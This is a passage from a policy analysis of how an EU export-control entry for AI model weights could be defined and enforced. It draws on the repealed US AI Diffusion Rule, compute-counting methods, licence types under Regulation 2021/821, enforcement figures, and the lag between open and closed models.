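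## What an entry for model weights would have to define

Whichever way the EU adopted an entry, a developer would have to be able to tell from it whether a particular file needed a licence. The United States is the only major government to have written such an entry. In January 2025 it added 4E091 to its control list, covering "'parameters' for an artificial intelligence model trained utilizing 10²⁶ or more 'operations'".

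### The American entry

The entry was part of the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, issued the rule. It defined parameters as any values learned during training, and operations as the calculations in the first round of training and any later round, but not data collection or curation.

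The bureau used the number of training operations, or compute, as a stand-in for a model's ability. It reasoned that, for a given design, more compute generally produces a better model, and that developers decide how much compute to use before they start training. It set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations because weights trained with less were already stored around the world and foreign developers offered similar models. It accepted that better measures might become available.

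Published weights fell outside the entry. The bureau thought that the benefits of letting developers publish without a licence outweighed the risks for the time being, and it knew of no open-weight model above the threshold. A developer could also train a published model further and keep the result private without needing a licence, up to a limit of 2.5 × 10²⁵ additional operations or a percentage explained below, whichever was higher. (The rule's introduction gives the first figure as 2 × 10²⁵.)

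The bureau also meant to exclude closed models weaker than the best open one, since nobody has much reason to steal a model worse than a free one. The note for this exempted closed models trained with fewer operations than a developer using the most efficient published methods would need to match the best open model on widely used benchmarks. Because the test compared operations rather than abilities, an inefficient developer could need a licence for a model worse than a free one.

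If somebody published a model that would take 3 × 10²⁶ operations to match, every closed model trained with fewer operations would leave the list that day. The limit for further training of published models would also rise, because the alternative limit was 25% of the same figure, here 7.5 × 10²⁵ operations. Exporters could classify their own models using official guidance, or ask the bureau to do it.

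The rule required a licence for every destination, with an exception for companies based in 18 partner countries and territories. For most other recipients, the bureau would normally refuse one. Ten EU Member States were among the 18, including France, Germany and Spain, but the other 17, including Poland and Austria, were not. The entry also covered weights that a foreign company had trained on chips subject to US controls, so the company in the running example might have needed American permission to send its weights from Paris to a Polish customer in Warsaw, a transfer that the EU Regulation normally leaves free. The rule put no new restrictions on API access.

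### Withdrawal without a trial

Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply. Two days earlier, the Commerce Department announced it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it, according to GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a legal decision from the audit office of the US Congress. A year later the rule was still legally in effect, and GAO found that Commerce had not taken the steps needed to repeal it.

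The Bureau of Industry and Security formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule on 19 November 2026 in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which states that the department never enforced the rule. The repeal removed 4E091 from the control list, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

The repeal is weak evidence about whether the definition would have worked. Commerce called the rule's policies "ill-conceived and counterproductive", and Morrison Foerster mention protests from industry and allied governments, but these objections were to the whole rule, which mostly dealt with chips. No exporter ever had to count operations under 4E091 or have an authority check the count.

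The November rule has no replacement entry for weights. One of its main controls applies to advanced chips for data centres that sell remote computing to companies based in Macau, China or other countries under a US arms embargo. The exporter needs a licence if it knows that the data centre will supply these companies with more than 12 million points of total processing performance, the score that Finland also uses. That equals 1,875 of the 6,400-point chips in the Finnish Act's example. US control has therefore moved from model weights to the computing power used to train models.

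The United States has also controlled particular models. Kelley and DiMolfetta (2026), in *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models*, reported in July that Commerce was about to lift controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Since Commerce never enforced 4E091, it must have used another power. Naming a model removes any doubt about what needs a licence, but a government can do it only once it knows the model exists. Annex I changes about once a year, so a list of names there would soon be out of date.

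### Working out the number of operations

The technical notes to 4E091 explain how to estimate compute for a simple network. As the network processes a piece of training data, each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 operations. Working backwards through the network to calculate how to adjust the weights takes about 4 more. For a language model, which reads text in fragments called tokens, this gives:

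operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

If the company trained its trillion-parameter model on 20 trillion tokens, it used 6 × 10¹² × 20 × 10¹² = 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, so the weights would be above the American threshold. With 15 trillion tokens, it used 9 × 10²⁵ operations, and the weights would be below the threshold. A model of this size reaches the threshold at about 16.7 trillion tokens.

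A developer can do this calculation before training starts. An authority can't check the result from the file, because both versions take up 2 terabytes and run on the same code. It would have to look at the developer's records, which it could compare with chip use. If the company rented 50,000 chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and kept them busy 40% of the time, training on 20 trillion tokens would take about 69 days, and on 15 trillion about 52. A bill for 69 days would cast doubt on a claim of 15 trillion tokens, although the company might reply that it had spent the other 17 days on failed runs and experiments.

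For models that use only some of their weights for each token, the formula should count only the weights used. If the company's model had a trillion parameters but used 100 billion at a time, training it on 20 trillion tokens would take about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the earlier figure. An entry based on the number of parameters would treat the two designs alike, while one based on operations would list only the design that uses all its weights.

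### How later changes blur the count

Developers usually change or copy a model after first training it. Most ways of doing so make the number of operations harder to establish or less informative.

In distillation, a smaller model learns from text that a larger one has written. Suppose the company trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 5 trillion tokens generated by its main model, which takes only 3 × 10²⁴ training operations. Under 4E091, if more than 10% of the training operations used unpublished text from one model, the developer also had to count the operations for generating the text and, if that model was closed, those for training it. Generation takes about 2 operations per parameter for each token, or 10²⁵ here, and the main model's training took 1.2 × 10²⁶. Counting both, the small model's total would be about 1.33 × 10²⁶.

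This rule would have stopped developers from passing a frontier model's abilities to an uncounted copy, but a small change in the share of generated text could sharply change a model's total. At 9% generated text, the same small model would count as 3 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a fortieth of the other total. The rule could also cover a tiny model for phones if it had been trained mainly on a frontier model's answers. A developer that had bought those answers through another company's API might not know how much compute was used to train the frontier model, and so could not calculate its own model's total.

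Reinforcement learning causes a different problem. The model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes successful behaviour more likely. Suppose the company takes the version trained on 15 trillion tokens, has it write 4 trillion tokens of attempts, and trains it on the most useful 1 trillion. The training adds 6 × 10²⁴ operations, for a total of 9.6 × 10²⁵. Counting the 8 × 10²⁴ operations used to write the attempts would bring the total to 1.04 × 10²⁶.

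Whether the weights exceeded the threshold would therefore depend on whether generating the attempts counted as training. The American notes included "all steps" of the training process but left out data collection. The 10% rule would not have applied, because only about 6% of the training operations used generated text. Developers that spend more of their compute on this kind of training would face the question more often.

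Merging combines the weights of two models, often by averaging them. Suppose the company makes two copies of a model that took 8 × 10²⁵ operations to train, then trains one on computer code and the other on chemistry, using 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations each time. Each copy totals 9.5 × 10²⁵ operations, which is below the threshold. Averaging them adds only a few trillion more. The merged model has benefited from all three rounds of training, which total 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations, but 4E091 did not specify how to count them.

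Rounding the weights to 4 bits, known as quantisation, should be easier to deal with. The rounded file comes from the same training, and the rule for foreign-made weights expressly included quantised or fine-tuned models. But the main text of the entry did not mention rounding, so an exporter might have argued that a rounded number was no longer a value "learned during training". An EU entry could prevent that argument by mentioning quantisation.

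Fine-tuning shows that compute is a weak measure of danger. The company might need only 10 million tokens to train its model to stop refusing dangerous requests, which takes 6 × 10¹⁹ operations, about one two-millionth of the original training. If the company had started from a published model, the American entry would have left the altered version uncontrolled. It would also have left uncontrolled a published model that the company privately trained on 100 billion tokens of successful cyberattacks, since that training takes only 6 × 10²³ operations.

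A fixed compute threshold also covers less over time as developers find ways to get the same abilities from less compute. If the compute needed halved each year, a model as good as one trained with 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations would take 6 × 10²⁵ a year later and fall below the threshold.

### Why the AI Act's threshold is not a substitute

The EU already uses a compute threshold in the AI Act, its general law on artificial intelligence. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk (a risk of large-scale harm) if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Both versions of the company's model took well over that number to train.

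The AI Act's presumption of systemic risk brings duties such as testing the model, reducing serious risks, reporting serious incidents and protecting the weights from theft. The developer can contest the presumption, and can keep selling the model while it carries out these duties. An export entry would instead block each transfer until an authority approved it, so a threshold set too low would burden developers more under export law. At 10²⁵ floating-point operations of training compute, an entry would cover many models that are no better than ones anyone can download.

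The two laws also need different rules for altered models. The Commission's 2025 guidelines on the AI Act generally treat a company that modifies someone else's model as the provider of a new one only if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original. That threshold is a sensible way to decide who should write the documentation, but it would be a poor export rule because modifying a model so that it no longer refuses dangerous requests may take almost no compute.

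The records that developers keep for the AI Act would still be useful. Developers must notify the Commission when a model reaches the Act's threshold or when they know that it will, so they already need an estimate of its compute. An export entry could use the same counting method with a higher threshold, so that developers wouldn't have to keep two sets of figures.

### Other ways to define what needs a licence

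Drafters could use something other than compute, or combine it with another test.

| Basis of the entry | Can an exporter apply it before shipping? | Can an authority check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Yes, if the entry settles what counts | Only with the developer's records |
| Ability at cyber or biological tasks | Only once the model exists, and only with a fixed test | Yes, if it has access to the model and skilled staff |
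| Specific application, such as facial recognition | Usually | Usually, from design documents and training data |
| Training know-how | For documents, mostly; for conversations, with difficulty | Rarely |
| Destination or recipient | Yes, for a direct sale | At first, but not after the recipient copies the file |

Capability tests come closest to measuring what governments worry about. An entry could cover the weights of a model that can break into a certain kind of network unaided, or guide a novice through a difficult laboratory procedure. It could therefore include a small, efficient model that a compute threshold would miss.

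The result depends heavily on how testers run the test. If a model succeeds in 2% of attempts, a single attempt will usually fail, but someone who can try 100 times has about an 87% chance of at least one success, if the attempts are independent. The entry would have to specify the number of attempts, the tools the model may use and how much extra training testers may give it to bring out its abilities. It should also require them to test a version that doesn't refuse requests, since whoever receives the weights can remove the refusals.

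Another difficulty is whether to publish the test questions. Annex I is public so that exporters can classify their own products. If the questions were public too, a developer could train its model to fail them, and some biological questions might themselves be dangerous to publish. If only the authority held the questions, developers could not classify their models without its help. A model and its 4-bit copy can also get different test results, although the recipient of the weaker copy may be able to restore the lost ability with further training.

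SIPRI suggests new entries for specific sensitive applications, such as facial recognition, either in the Wassenaar Arrangement or at EU level. The software and technology controls in these entries would include parameters that make training data and models easier to classify. An entry for facial recognition might specify how many faces a system can search and how often it finds the right one. Annex I already works in a similar way, and developers normally know whether they have built a facial recognition system.

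An entry for models designed for facial recognition would not cover the trillion-parameter model. If the entry instead covered any model able to recognise faces to the stated standard, it might include a general model that the company sells for reading invoices. Entries defined by application are therefore better suited to narrow systems, including specialised biological models trained with far fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

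Combining a control on know-how with a compute threshold could leave valuable know-how uncontrolled. Under the "required" test, the know-how would have to be peculiarly responsible for reaching the listed number of operations. A method for keeping 50,000 chips running together for months might qualify. A rival would probably place more value on a data recipe that produced an equally good model with half the compute, but that recipe might not qualify. An entry for know-how would need to describe the important methods separately, and publishing that description could help the rival.

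Destination rules are easy to apply but don't identify the item, so they can only supplement one of the other tests. The American rule depended on both the recipient's location and where its ultimate parent company had its headquarters, because a subsidiary can pass a file to its parent in minutes. An EU general export authorisation for close partners could include a similar condition on ownership.

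### What a usable EU entry would contain

Compute is the best starting point because it is the only one of these measures that a developer can calculate before a general-purpose model exists, but it is too crude to decide every case. Capability tests would work better as grounds for exemption than as the main rule. Weights above a compute threshold would need a licence unless an authority had found that the model lacked certain dangerous abilities. Developers would not need access to secret tests to know whether their weights required a licence, and they would have a reason to submit their models for testing. Separate entries defined by application could cover dangerous specialised models below the threshold.

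The entry would first have to define weights itself, because bare weights fit neither "software" nor "technology" well. A usable definition would cover weights in any format or precision, with or without the code, and would include parts of a file so that exporters could not avoid the control by sending it in pieces. The entry's place on the list would also affect whether know-how for developing weights is controlled. If the drafters put weights in section 4D, with computer software, entry 4E001 would probably extend to that know-how, because it covers technology for listed software. If they put weights in section 4E, as the United States did, know-how would need separate wording.

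A training compute threshold would need a number and a counting method. The method would have to cover the compute used to generate training text, the compute used for attempts in reinforcement learning, and models made by merging others. Drafters could count all compute that contributed to the final weights, which is harder to evade, or only the compute used in the training itself, which is easier to check. They would also have to decide who may change the number, and how often, as training becomes more efficient.

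The simplest rule for altered models is that any version of listed weights stays listed, however little further training it has had. Distilled models need a different rule, or the entry would cover every small model trained on a large model's output. The drafters could set a minimum share of generated text in the training data, as the United States did, or require a test of the small model's abilities. They would also have to decide whether a private version of a published model could ever need a licence.

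An exclusion for closed models weaker than the best open one would keep the entry from controlling models less capable than one anyone can download. Somebody would have to compare the models and publish the result, and an obvious candidate is the Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models under the AI Act. The drafters would have to choose between comparing the models' abilities directly and comparing the number of operations used to train them, as the American note did. They would also have to specify what happens to pending licence applications when a better open model appears.

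Deciding whether the first publication of listed weights should require a licence is harder. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that developers lose control of weights once they publish them. If so, a licence for the file could have no effect after release. The United States let developers publish without a licence. If an EU entry did not mention publication, BAFA's practice suggests that a developer in Germany would need a licence for the release, but authorities elsewhere might disagree.

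Exporters would need a way to get a binding classification before they ship, with a deadline for the answer. The authority classifying the weights would need the right to see training logs and computing bills, and to test the model. This could be the exporter's national authority, perhaps after consulting its counterparts in other member states, or a single EU body. National decisions would fit the present system, but two member states might classify the same weights differently.

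## What a licence requirement for weights would achieve in practice

If Annex I listed closed weights above some threshold, and the trillion-parameter model met it, the company could still export the file with a licence. The type of licence would depend on the destination and on who would hold the file, and for some destinations little would change for the company.

### Which licence the company would need

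For its American data centre, the company could use EU001, one of eight general export authorisations in Annex II of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2021). EU001 covers exports to the same ten close partners that Article 8 exempts, including the United States and the United Kingdom. The company would not have to apply, but it would have to notify its national authority within 30 days of the first export, or beforehand if its Member State required it, and might have to register. It could not use EU001 if it knew of an Article 4 use or the authority had informed it of one.

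EU001 applies to everything in Annex I except a short list of items, so it would automatically cover a new entry for weights. The Commission can remove items from EU001's scope, and would need to remove weights if it wanted officials to examine each transfer to the United States.

Leaving weights in EU001 would create some gaps. The authorisation depends on the destination, not on who owns the recipient, so a Chinese company's London subsidiary could receive the file. Unlike several other general authorisations, EU001 also has no condition about onward sales. An American customer could therefore pass a copy to a firm in Brazil without asking any EU authority, and the United States repealed its own entry for weights in November 2026.

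If the company had planned that second step from the start, an authority would very probably treat Brazil as the real destination. The position is less clear if the company decides only later to sell a copy from its American server. The sale could be a new export, because staff in the EU decide to send the file. It could also be brokering, which means arranging a sale between two non-EU countries and normally needs a licence only in connection with an Article 4 use.

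EU007 lets a company send listed software and technology to its own subsidiaries and sister companies in 16 further countries, including Brazil, India, Israel and Singapore. The company must wholly own the subsidiary, and whoever ultimately controls the company must be in the EU or an EU001 country. The subsidiary may use what it receives only for commercial product development, and must delete it when that work ends or if another company buys the subsidiary.

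A wholly owned laboratory in Singapore could therefore fine-tune the model under EU007. It probably could not run the model for paying customers, because that is not development. Read literally, the conditions also bar it from giving an improved version to anyone else, because any resulting product must stay under the exporter's control. A joint venture with a local partner would not qualify for EU007.

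Most other transfers would need an individual or global licence, both normally valid for up to two years.

| Transfer | Likely licence | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|
| Copy to its US data centre | EU001 | Notify the authority of the first use |
| Copy to its wholly owned laboratory in Singapore, for fine-tuning | EU007 | Register, give 30 days' notice, run a compliance programme and report every year |
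| Copy for one customer in Brazil | Individual | Apply, normally with the customer's end-use statement |
| Copies for several customers in Brazil and India | Global | Apply, and normally run a compliance programme |
| Training procedure for a partner in Brazil | Individual, if the entry also covers know-how | Apply, normally with the partner's end-use statement |
| Publishing the file | None fits well | See below |

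An individual licence covers one end user or consignee, but a published file can have any number of end users. A global licence can list countries instead, but to cover publication it would have to list every country outside the EU, including North Korea. A licence requirement would therefore work much like a ban on publishing listed weights if publication counted as an export and the entry did not exempt it.

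### How an authority would decide

Before licensing an export to the Brazilian customer, the authority would need complete information about the end user, the destination and the intended use. It would then check whether another Member State had already refused an essentially identical transaction, meaning one for the same recipient and an item with essentially the same technical characteristics. If it found a possible match, it would consult that state, which would have ten working days to reply, or longer if the authorities needed more information. The authority could still grant the licence, but would have to explain its decision to the other Member States and the Commission. The Regulation leaves the overall deadline for a decision to national law or practice.

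An end-use statement is weaker evidence of how a buyer will use a general model than of how it will use most listed goods. A bank can truthfully state that it wants the weights for customer service and start using them the next day to look for software flaws. It would need no new equipment, and an inspector would have nothing to see. The authority would learn more by asking who owns the bank, who could copy the file, where the backups would be and whether the bank had the skills to retrain the model.

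The authority could also attach conditions, such as requiring that the file stay encrypted whenever the bank was not running it. It can suspend or revoke a licence later, but that would only stop the company from sending further copies. For weights, the authority's control therefore depends almost entirely on its decision before the first transfer.

### The compliance programme and the records

Under the Regulation, a compliance programme should be proportionate to the exporter's circumstances. For weights, the most important part would be control over access. SIPRI lists data and access management among exporters' compliance needs, and warns that some companies and researchers may not realise they are exporters. For example, an engineer who adds a colleague in Toronto to a project folder may not think of this as an export.

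Exporters must keep records for at least five years from the end of the year in which the export took place. The records must identify the item, the quantity, the exporter, the recipient and, where known, the end use and end user. Providers of technical assistance have a similar duty. "Quantity" means little for a file that anyone can copy, so a useful record would show which version was exported, when, and which accounts could open it. A company would also have to keep records of transfers within the EU for three years, even though most of these need no licence.

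### What the 2024 figures show

In its June 2026 report, the European Commission counted EUR 77.6 billion of authorised dual-use trade in 2024, up from EUR 71 billion in 2023. The 2024 total covered 133,470 authorisations and notifications. About two-thirds of these were uses of the general export authorisation EU001, under which officials do not normally decide on each export. Member States issued 18,549 individual licences. Global licences accounted for 47% of the value, although many contain estimated or open-ended amounts.

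Member States refused 487 transactions, about one for every 38 individual licences they issued. They were somewhat stricter with surveillance products, issuing 293 authorisations and 13 refusals. China was the largest destination for individual licences, accounting for EUR 9.6 billion, or 36% of their value. If past practice held, a licence requirement would therefore not keep most items away from China. Authorities might treat frontier weights differently, but only if governments agreed that they should.

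Member States also reported 270 infringements, up from 192 the year before, and 144 penalties, up from 122. The rise could mean that exporters broke the rules more often or that authorities found more of the breaches. The penalties may not relate to the same year's infringements, so dividing one figure by the other would not give a conviction rate.

These figures do not show how often companies send listed files abroad without a licence. None of them separates electronic transfers from physical shipments. Software for telecommunications and information security made up 8% of global licences by number, but the report does not show whether the software left on a drive or over a network. It compares the value of authorised trade with the EU's exports of goods, which is a poor comparison for files. The totals also do not show how many infringements involved software or technology.

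### How authorities could detect a transfer

Authorities rarely see an electronic transfer as it happens, so they depend largely on the forensic audits that SIPRI describes. The Regulation requires Member States to give their authorities the power to gather information on any order or transaction involving dual-use items, and this may include the power to enter an exporter's premises.

An auditor could start with contracts, payments and cloud bills, then compare them with the list of accounts that had access to the weights. Network logs might show a large transfer, and a digital fingerprint could match a copy found elsewhere to the original. However, the fingerprint changes if somebody rounds the weights to 4 bits or alters even one of them.

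Traffic volume would not reliably reveal a transfer either. Somebody who spread the 2-terabyte file over 30 days would send only about 6 megabits a second, which is roughly the rate of one high-definition video stream and far less than an AI company's normal traffic. An audit is therefore much more likely to catch a company that sold the weights under an ordinary contract than an employee who wanted to hide the transfer.

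Resources are also limited. The European Commission reports that in 2024 Member States had the equivalent of 415 full-time staff administering the controls and carried out 1,353 compliance audits. Over 12,000 exporters were using EU general authorisations alone. An entry for frontier weights would add few exporters, so authorities could feasibly audit each new one regularly. Finding or training auditors who understand how model developers store and move their files would be harder.

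### What a licence requirement would miss

A licence requirement applies only when someone exports the item, so it would not restrict what the company did with the model inside the EU. The company could use it for any lawful purpose or sell a copy to a foreign-owned firm in Warsaw. That firm would need a licence to send the file to its owners outside the EU, but the authority might never find out if it sent the file without one.

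The licence requirement would also not apply to models that developers train and keep outside the EU, which include nearly all the models a European government is likely to worry about. They could also include the company's next model, if the company rented chips abroad for the training run. The finished weights would then never have been in the EU, and the company would have exported only its code, data and know-how, which the entry might not cover.

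A licence requirement would do little to prevent theft, because thieves would not apply for a licence. A hacker who copied the weights to a foreign server would be breaking export law as well as other laws, but the extra offence would hardly deter a foreign intelligence service.

The requirement would probably not cover remote access either, because selling a model's answers may not count as exporting its weights. A foreign army could keep asking the model questions until the company noticed and cut it off. A rival developer could use the answers to train its own model. If the exclusion for information in the public domain stayed as it is, the requirement would also not cover weights that anyone could already download.

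### How far open models are behind

The value of control depends on how long the best closed models stay ahead of those that anyone can download.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures in days how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones, using an index that combines several tests. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. A closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, had reached the same score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

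Other measurements give broadly similar results. The research organisation Epoch AI found that the lag averaged four months between January and May 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated a lag of about 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete. A report by Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, put the lag at two to five months on some tests, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026).

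These figures may understate how far behind open models are. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of 4–6 months on public ones but 8–10 months on private ones. Developers can train their models on public test questions, deliberately or by accident, so the private results are probably a better guide to ability on new tasks. The gap is also larger for cyber abilities. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the best open-weight model 6–7 months behind.

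All these comparisons start from the date a closed model was released to the public. As Raschka points out, developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If a developer used a model internally for four months before releasing it, a thief or an early buyer could gain those four months on top of the published lag.

### What a few months are worth

Supporters of control can argue that a six-month lead matters a great deal in cybersecurity, so a delay would be useful even if everyone else then caught up. A state with the strongest model might find flaws unknown to others, while defenders with the same model could use the time to fix them.

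Opponents can reply that open models are already dangerous enough that attackers have less need of better ones. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, had turned published security fixes for six releases of the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates. This cost roughly $1,000 per release.

The experiment partly supports both sides. It shows that withholding closed weights would not prevent serious attacks, but published fixes had already pointed to the flaws it used. Unknown flaws are usually harder to find, so a stronger model could still help an attacker in ways that GLM-5.3 could not.

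Slow licensing could also use up much of a short lead. If an authority took 60 days to decide, nearly two-thirds of a 93-day lead would pass before a legitimate customer received the file. If the entry excluded models weaker than the best open one, the company's model might no longer be controlled long before a two-year licence expired.

The most serious objection for the EU is that no European model appears among the leaders in Raschka's comparison. If the trillion-parameter model were weaker than Kimi K3.1 Pro, a licence requirement would burden its developer without denying a hostile state any useful ability. An EU control would then matter mainly for American weights stored in European data centres. It could stop their export to countries not covered by EU001, but it might also encourage American developers to keep their best weights in the United States.

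This could change if Chinese developers stopped publishing their best models. Some already keep certain models closed. Alibaba, for instance, offered Qwen 3.6 Plus only through an API, according to Epoch AI's data. If others did the same, the gap between open and closed models would probably grow, and closed European weights would be more worth protecting. A new entry takes months to adopt, which is a reason to draft one before it is needed.

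### Stopping a sale and securing the file

A licence requirement would close some gaps in the current end-use controls. The sales to a maker of conventional missiles and to the interior ministry looking for dissidents would both need a licence, and the authority could refuse it without proving that the company knew about the buyer's plans.

A licence requirement could also delay a takeover. If an investor in a country not covered by general export authorisation EU001 bought the company and wanted the weights moved to its own servers there, the company would need a licence because the weights would leave the EU, even if the company still owned them. This is probably more realistic than a direct sale to a hostile army. Developers of closed models rarely sell copies of their best weights, because a customer with a copy no longer has to pay for access. Their commercial interests therefore already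 prevent many of the transfers that a licence requirement would stop.

The argument that control would make developers secure their weights is weaker. A company that has to record every export has a reason to know where each copy is and who can open it, and knowing this would also help it guard against theft. But since a theft is probably not an export by the company, export law would punish careless sharing by an engineer more readily than poor server security. The AI Act's duty to protect weights against theft addresses the problem more directly.

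Export control could add more by setting security conditions for the recipient. An authority could refuse to license a copy for a Brazilian data centre until the operator limited administrators' access and agreed to inspections. These conditions would protect the weights where European inspectors have no powers of their own, although the authority would need the operator's cooperation to check compliance.

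### Costs to developers and researchers

A Brazilian bank that wants to run a model on its own servers could wait for the company to get an export licence or download Kimi K3.1 Pro the same day. The open model also has a price advantage, since the Hugging Face report found that open models cost about a tenth as much as leading closed ones in some uses, according to 凤凰网. Even if the authority approved the sale, the company might already have lost the customer.

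Controlling publication would do more commercial harm. When Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in July 2026, demand exceeded its computing capacity, and it stopped accepting new subscriptions within three days. Krywko (2026) explains in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that publishing the weights could spread the model far beyond Moonshot's own infrastructure, because other organisations could host it. A European developer with few chips might want to publish its weights for the same reason. If it needed a licence to publish and its Chinese rival did not, the EU would give up some of its market without making the strongest open models harder to get.

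Supporters can answer that a high threshold would affect only a handful of developers, who can afford a compliance team, and that EU001 would cover their transfers to the United States and the United Kingdom. This answer is convincing for most commercial activity but less so for research. A university that receives weights from a developer may have no compliance team, and its partners may be in India or South Korea, which EU001 does not cover.

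A licence requirement could hinder safety research in particular. An outside tester often needs the weights to study how a model works or see what it can do after further training. If the tester were in India, the company would need an individual or global licence, which could delay the test until after the model's release. Member States could reduce this delay with a national general authorisation for transfers to approved testing organisations, on condition that the organisations keep the weights secure and delete them afterwards.
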